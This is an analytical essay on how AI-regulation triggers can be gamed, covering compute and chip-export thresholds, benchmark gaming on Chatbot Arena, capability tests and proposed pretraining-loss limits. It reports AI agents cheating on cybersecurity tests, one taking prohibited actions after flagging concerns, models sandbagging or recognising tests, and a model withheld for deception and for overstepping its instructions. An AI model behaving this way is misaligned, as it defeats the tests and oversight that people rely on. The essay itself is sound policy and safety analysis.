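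Nvidia said publicly that the A800 met the government's test. Officials had limited the connection speed between chips because training a large model requires thousands of them to exchange data constantly. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data or exchange it while they calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 was one of the strongest open models of its time, but the chips used to train it fell outside the export rule, and its training took about a third of the compute that would have triggered the EU's rule.

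In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped considering connection speed and required a licence for any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, which covered both the A800 and the H800. It also added limits on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without these limits, a manufacturer could have sold several small, powerful chips to do the work of one large one. A lower tier of restrictions began at a performance of 2,400 for most chips, or 1,600 for denser ones.

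Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 2,368, just over 1 percent below the 2,400 limit. Its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the stricter limit applied.

The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's processing power and was much worse for training. However, its memory was faster, and the rule set no limit on memory speed. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating. The H20 was therefore well suited to running models, which became more important as developers began having models reason at length before answering.

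In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

The limit of 4,800 is still in force in late 2026, but exceeding it no longer means officials will probably refuse a licence. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications for China case by case if the chip's performance was below 21,000 and its memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This made Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the H20's processing performance, eligible for this review. The department attached conditions, including testing in the United States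 and a cap on sales volume.

The tighter rules had some effect. Nvidia gave up useful capability each time it redesigned a chip, and much more with the H20 than with the A800. But it could choose which feature to sacrifice, and it kept the unrestricted features that customers valued most. It also had months or years to sell each chip before officials responded.

### The case for compute thresholds, and some repairs

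Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms, because they see compute as a first filter for picking out developers whose models deserve closer attention. Tests can then establish what those models can do. With a threshold, small companies and universities don't have to prove that their models are harmless. Regulators can also apply it before there is a model to test.

Compute is also hard to misreport. Someone hiding half of a large training run would have to explain the chip purchases, cloud bills and computer logs, and would need many colleagues to keep quiet. By contrast, one person can lower a score on a dangerous-capability test by writing worse prompts.

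Missed alarms from a compute threshold are more serious than false alarms. A false alarm makes the developer of a weak model that used a lot of compute write some reports, while a missed alarm may leave a dangerous model without closer review. Efficiency gains and distillation mostly cause missed alarms, which will become more common if the threshold stays fixed.

The EU has the strongest legal remedy. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can consider the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

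California gave its officials less power. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the definitions. SB 1047, the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed a state body to reset the compute threshold from 2027. It also had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to the Assembly's analysis of that bill.

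Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic proposes, would be simpler and would cover many efficient models, but it would also cover more weak ones. California's revenue test would limit the extra burden on small companies, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model from the heavier duties. Developers would also keep getting more capability from each operation, so legislators would have to revisit the threshold regularly.

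Anti-circumvention clauses address particular ways around a threshold. Cumulative counting stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting up its training, and including affiliates' revenue stops it from doing so by moving a model to a small subsidiary. New York's deleted clause would have addressed distillation. These clauses work best against methods legislators have already thought of. Officials needed the power to restrict the H20 chip by letter because they had not anticipated it when they wrote their limits.

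A regulator with the discretion to designate any model can also come under pressure to exempt one. California's latest proposals would rely less on the amount of compute used in training. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include state standards for all AI companies and independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Such testing could catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train, provided the tests were hard to game.

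## Capability tests and benchmark scores

A capability test measures what a model can do, which a count of operations can't. But testers have to decide which tasks to set, how much help to give the model, what counts as success and which results to report. Each decision can raise or lower the score, and a biased choice is often hard to tell from a sensible one.

### How testers reach a finding

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that METR expects the model to complete successfully 50% of the time. Tests for dangerous capabilities follow much the same procedure.

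METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose answers a computer can check. A narrow choice of tasks can lower a model's score. For example, a model that reads images badly but gives excellent written advice would score low on a biology test based on laboratory photographs.

Tasks can also be too easy or too hard to tell models apart. In the formal model that Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, propose, a question's power to distinguish between the leading AI models is

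φ(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*),

where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the leading models, and *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches ability. Suppose that every leading model can answer 70 of a test's 100 questions and none can answer another 20. Only 10 questions separate the models, and if 5 of those have leaked into training data, the test has 5 useful questions left.

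Leaks of test material usually raise scores. A developer may train on the material deliberately, or collect it by accident with other web data. An AI agent (a model that uses tools such as a web browser to complete tasks) may also find the answer during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" when the agent uses information that it would not have in the real situation.

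The next stage is elicitation. METR's staff try out prompts and software tools on a small set of tasks, then test the model on a separate, larger set to avoid tuning their methods to the tasks that count. Weak elicitation is probably the easiest way to lower a score, because testers only have to make less effort. The score also depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. If a model solves a task one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, it has about a 65 percent chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report 10 percent, but someone who wants to misuse the model can keep trying, at least on tasks where success is easy to recognise.

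Research summaries in METR's *Notes* indicate that models can increasingly recognise tests and may act differently in them. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an automated review of the model's reasoning to help determine that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. The outside test therefore relied partly on OpenAI's own statements.

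Testers then have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. METR runs each task six times, flags any run in which the model may have cheated, and has several people review the flagged runs. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 runs, passes by cheating in 20, and fails the other 40. Its score is 60 percent if the tester counts the cheating runs as successes, 50 percent if the tester drops them, and 40 percent if the tester counts them as failures. Testers usually count them as failures, but this may understate the danger, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried.

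Automatic scoring can also be too generous. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

Finally, someone compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is solving half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a model solves 18 out of a sample of 40 such tasks. Its score of 45 percent is below the threshold, but a model whose true rate is above 50 percent could easily get the same score through bad luck. If the tester wants at most a 5 percent chance of clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold, the model must solve no more than 14 of the 40.

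This safety margin works only if the tester runs the test once. A developer that ran it ten times, with fresh tasks each time, and reported only the lowest score would clear a model at the threshold about a third of the time.

A developer can also delay reporting its results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a developer publishes a result three months late, the newest models will typically have a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as the one reported.

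### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of score inflation in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating strong opponents, and the site ranks the models by score. The ranking became a standard reference for journalists and the AI industry, and some prediction-market contracts pay out based on it.

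In April 2025, Meta's specially tuned version of Llama 4 scored 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, and took second place. When the organisers added the downloadable version, it came 32nd. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to appeal to voters. They also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge the answers for themselves, and updated their policies to emphasise fair and reproducible results.

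Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one entry. They analysed about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 from January to March 2025.

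To find out how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them in the ranking. Two different versions of another of their models scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce, since each score had a margin of error of around 20 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed from one another, and a company gains more by choosing among versions that differ. It is unclear how much more, because the gain in the paper's simulations is given as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

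Some of that gain is real, because voters may prefer the chosen version. But a company can please these voters without making its model much better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test designed to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Private testing also gave companies more of this data, because each extra version received its own questions from the public.

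Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Chatbot Arena and had asked the organisers why its model appeared in so few contests. The organisers disputed several findings. They said they had disclosed private testing in 2024, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. The researchers wanted them to publish every score anyway and to limit how many versions a company could test at once.

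No AI rule depends on a Chatbot Arena score, and an inflated score on a dangerous-capability test would tend to cause a false alarm. Selective reporting is more worrying for tests of safeguards, such as one that counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A high score there is reassuring, so a developer that tried 27 versions and published the best result could cause a missed alarm.

### Agents that cheat

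AI agents can inflate their own scores without help from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this in cybersecurity tests, without prompting any model to cheat. It counted an agent as cheating if the agent went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An AI monitor read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions, but it may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Every frontier model in the study tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway.

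Cheating complicates the use of test scores as triggers because it can be evidence of the danger the test is meant to detect. Suppose an agent is supposed to break into one computer and instead breaks into the one that holds the answers. It has failed the exercise but shown some skill at hacking, and a tester who records only a zero would lose that information.

### When models outgrow the tests

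METR's November report found that AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, and that they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. In May 2026, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its older tasks.

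Longer tasks are expensive because METR has to find out how long they take people. A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR has often had to estimate these times instead. In the task set it introduced in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

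*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in the human completion times would matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons were much less certain. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47 percent. If METR had timed people who were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

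If the same factor of 2.3 applied to a reading of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate of progress, the horizon grows by that factor in a little over four months, so a trigger set at a particular time horizon could fire four months too early or too late through honest error alone. A developer that wanted to influence the date could argue over which people METR should time. A trigger based on the doubling time would be less sensitive to such errors, though ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time too.

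METR also set tasks that require more judgement, and models did worse on them. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations they produced useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These tasks are closer to a researcher's work, so they are a better guide to whether AI could automate AI research. But a person has to mark the answers, and it is easier to sway someone's opinion of a research proposal than to change whether a program runs. As the automatic tests run out, companies also have to rely more on their own judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

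### GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these weaknesses, tests have held back at least one major release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it had a commercial reason to overlook the results.

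The case is weaker evidence about triggers than it might seem. The results concerned the model's behaviour, not whether it had reached a dangerous level of capability, and OpenAI both ran the tests and decided what was good enough. OpenAI also lost fairly little by holding the model back, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

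The closest precedent for a product that behaves differently under test comes from the car industry. Regulators used to measure exhaust emissions by running a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise this test. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car ran its emissions controls properly during the test but weakened them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

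Researchers exposed this fraud while trying to show that diesel cars could meet strict emissions limits on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, thought that diesel cars were cleaner in the United States than in Europe. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. Their 2014 report found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

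Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including nearly 600,000 in the United States. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Buying back cars, compensating owners and other legal costs brought its total bill to more than €30 billion. US courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison.

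The European Union added a test on public roads, using portable equipment like that of the West Virginia engineers. It had been developing the test since 2011, and the scandal increased the pressure to finish. The test became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. Traffic, hills and weather vary on the road, so a manufacturer can't program a car to recognise one fixed pattern. But member states pushed for a lenient threshold, and cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, which for a diesel car meant 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80.

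AI tests share the weakness that Volkswagen exploited. If a test is predictable, a product can do well only under test conditions, and repeating the test under the same conditions won't reveal this. The remedy also partly applies to AI, since outsiders can compare a developer's test results with how the released model behaves in ordinary use. Hidden or randomised tests would serve a similar purpose.

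However, monitoring everyday use may miss a dangerous ability that the official test also missed. A car pollutes whenever someone drives it, so an instrument can measure the pollution, but an AI model may never show a dangerous ability in ordinary use because few users ask for it or know how to bring it out.

Responsibility is also harder to establish than it was at Volkswagen, where engineers wrote the software on purpose and left code and emails that investigators could find. A model may learn during training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so there may be no employee at fault and no line of code that produces the behavior.

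The West Virginia engineers also didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, because anyone could get a Jetta. Outsiders can rarely test an AI model without the developer's permission before its release, which is when many triggers are supposed to work.

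## Pretraining loss as a shared limit

Measuring pretraining loss takes fewer judgement calls than testing capabilities, because nobody has to choose tasks, write prompts or mark answers. A developer runs the model over a text it has not seen and calculates how well it predicted each token. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Within days, critics published ways to game such a limit, before anyone had adopted one.

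### How loss works

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. It does this by giving a probability to every token that could come next. If a test text has *N* tokens, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

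A model that gave three tokens probabilities of 80, 50 and 25 percent would have a loss of (0.22 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 3, or 0.77. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Perplexity, the term in the title of Pachocki's post, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.70 the perplexity is about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

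Loss also measures compression. A program can use the model's predictions to store a token of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file. Pachocki argues that AI's intelligence comes mainly from training a good compressor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness it. On this view, a model predicts the next line of a program better if it can work out what the program does. Published models that compress text better also tend to score higher on benchmarks.

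### What Pachocki proposed

OpenAI measures its loss on a fixed set of text that comes from its own codebase and is kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and he points out that developers may not be testing for them yet. This is the best argument for using loss as an indicator, because a fall in loss may warn of abilities that nobody has predicted, while a capability test can only detect an ability that someone thought to look for.

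He also expects these models to be harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. Pachocki's September essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), warns that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. Lower loss may therefore bring new capabilities and also weaken the company's main way of detecting whether the model itself is misusing them.

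The proposal, which Davidmanheim quotes at length, is for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow.

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. His range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new capabilities will appear. He also did not say who would judge whether a company had kept to the limit, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026).

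The milestone could be easier to manipulate than the loss. A company that had reached the limit would have a strong reason to decide that its latest monitoring method was good enough. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

### How fast the loss is falling

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, examines the losses OpenAI published for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. It finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. This calculation excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. The paper also discusses what further data would help to explain the change.

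OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

The newer rate may not last. The forum user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. gw doesn't claim this definitely happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline explanation.

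The philosopher Toby Ord also raised the concern that some of the change may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change, starting with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI divided text into tokens.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same sudden change. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested a possible reason, which is that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. Whatever the reason for the gap, it makes a threshold harder to choose, because the same fall in loss may bring a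 large gain in capability at one time and a small one at another.

### Comparing companies

Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 63,000-byte text (a byte is roughly one character of English).

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Tokens in the text | 14,000 | 18,000 |
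| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Total loss | 9,800 | 10,800 |
| Bits per byte | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Company B's model predicts the text less well than Company A's but has a lower loss per token, because B divides the text into more pieces and each piece is easier to guess. Under a limit of 0.65 per token, B would have to stop training better models, while A, which has the better model, could continue.

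The last row corrects for this. Dividing the loss per token by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing that by the number of bytes per token gives bits per byte. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* makes a similar correction by adjusting every model's result to one company's tokens. Adjusted to A's 14,000 tokens, B's total loss of 10,800 comes to 0.77 per token, which is clearly worse than A's.

Without a correction, a developer could also change its reported loss by changing its tokens. If B switched to 4.5-byte tokens and its model predicted the text exactly as well as before, its reported loss would rise from 0.60 to 0.77.

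Anthropic's shorter tokens put it in B's position, and Davidmanheim objected that an unadjusted limit would favour OpenAI, the company that had proposed it. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint is that a good-faith proposal should not leave others to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

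Even in bits per byte, the two companies' published figures would not be comparable, because each company tests on its own data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared test set.

A shared test set would give developers an unusual incentive to do worse on it. Leaked test questions normally benefit developers by raising their scores, but under a limit on loss, a leak would lower the loss and bring the developer closer to the limit. A developer that knew what kind of text was in the test might therefore leave similar text out of its training data, which would raise its test loss by more than it harmed the model's general abilities.

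### Raising the loss on purpose

Larsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, since people can easily avoid one letter when they write. But if it assigns zero probability to a token that appears in the test, its loss is infinite, because −ln *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

An infinite loss would be obvious, but a developer could instead raise the loss by a small amount. Suppose that one token in 500 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each one then adds about 20.7 to the total loss, which raises the average loss by about 0.04. This would delay reaching a limit by about three months at the rate of progress since February 2026, and would have caused a delay of almost two years at the earlier rate.

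A developer could also raise a model's loss by making it overconfident, without changing which answer it ranks as most likely. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower loss is not always the more accurate one. For example, when choosing between two options, a model that is right 90 percent of the time but always gives its answer a 99.9 percent probability has a loss of 0.69. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and always gives its answer an 80 percent probability has a loss of 0.50.

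Stein-Perlman expects such tricks to be easy. He thinks a developer could surely increase the loss while doing only trivial harm to the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging a model's loss on a particular dataset would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

They may both be right, because changing the number is easier than hiding how it changed. A weak result on a capability test may just mean that the testers didn't try very hard, but teaching a model to avoid a letter requires altering the training data or the code, which leaves evidence. Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the data and the code, and perhaps give the model extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

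Auditors would have more trouble with changes that have an innocent explanation. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in a text, which could affect its next-token prediction loss. It might also add training data that happens to worsen the loss in a way that is hard to undo. Larsen and colleagues concede that it could be unclear whether such a change counts as gaming. They expect people to notice the worst abuses and hope that developers would then improve the standard.

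### Equal loss, unequal ability

A developer doesn't need any of these tricks if it can improve its models without lowering their pretraining loss. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this improvement, or the benefit of letting a model reason at length before it answers.

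oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on a general capability index, taken from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The effect is smaller in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

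Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether he calculated the loss on code, web pages or other text.

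If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is. Under a limit, companies would put more money and talent into the methods still allowed, so progress could well be faster than his figure implies.

Putting more effort into reinforcement learning would be avoidance, not manipulation, because the reported loss would be accurate. An auditor who checked the training data and code would find nothing wrong.

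Loss has been more informative in 2026. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall again with GPT-5.3, according to Mowshowitz. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than earlier models and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A limit on loss may therefore restrain the kind of progress companies are making now, though it would have done little between 2023 and 2025.

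### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures, going back to the first Claude model. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

His first objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. He also warns that a developer can change the measured loss by how it organises training or formats the evaluation. His third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

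Pachocki described one such danger in his September essay. If developers train a seemingly well-behaved model hard enough to achieve very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good principles to justify whatever achieves them. A limit on pretraining loss could therefore slow pretraining, which worries Pachocki, but expand later training, which he also considers risky. This is an argument for a rule that covers both stages.

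Kaplan instead proposes tracking models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, all together. oaoage reports that Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers. Kaplan describes his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

A set of measures like this would make it harder for a company to escape a limit by switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because the gains would show up in the overall capability score. But that score comes from tests, so weak elicitation could lower it. A model that recognised a test of its ability to evade monitoring might also hide that ability. Adding pretraining loss to the set would help with both problems, because it doesn't depend on prompts or the model's cooperation. Pachocki's wording allows for this combination,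 since it mentions "other measurements".

### Whether a flawed limit would help

Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still support the idea. They concluded that a simple version, in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months, would be good but not as good as other ways to slow AI development. They support the idea on the assumption that a reasonable third party would judge compliance.

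They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They see this as evidence that the limit is incomplete, not as evidence that it is harmful. Companies could add further restrictions once they had a working standard.

Their greater worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could break the agreement and use them to catch up very quickly. Progress would also be very fast if the companies agreed to relax the limit. Larsen and colleagues still expect a delay to be worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research into better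 training methods.

Stein-Perlman shares this worry, and would rather limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a plan for this, in which each company would log all its computing work and label its purpose. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's computing power to 20 percent, and serving customers takes up 51 percent. This would slow both the discovery and the use of new methods, though a company that left the agreement could quickly move its chips back to research.

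Companies could game this limit too, by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to exploit its loopholes. They think additional checks could keep the error at around 6 percent.

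## Companies that judge and rewrite their own thresholds

A limit on pretraining loss would at least give auditors a number to recompute, but many company thresholds have no such number. The company's own staff decide whether a threshold has been reached after weighing test scores, surveys and forecasts. The company can therefore affect the outcome by judging the evidence differently or by rewriting the threshold.

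Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is the best-documented example. The company's public position went from "not yet" in August 2026 to "met" in November, and an outside evaluator was examining its data for most of that time.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Zinner describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace. For the second to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

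All of this takes judgement, including the choice of baseline. Anthropic compares its current pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose its models gained 20 points on some index in the past year. If the baseline is 10 points a year, progress has doubled, but if it is 11, progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, probably in large part for reasons other than help from AI. Counting those months as a period without much help from AI would raise the baseline and make the threshold harder to meet.

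Doubling the pace of progress is also much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. Capabilities grow partly because developers use more computing power and partly because they find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the speed-up needed by now is around tenfold.

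Anthropic could therefore describe the same situation with very different numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

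### From "not yet" to "met"

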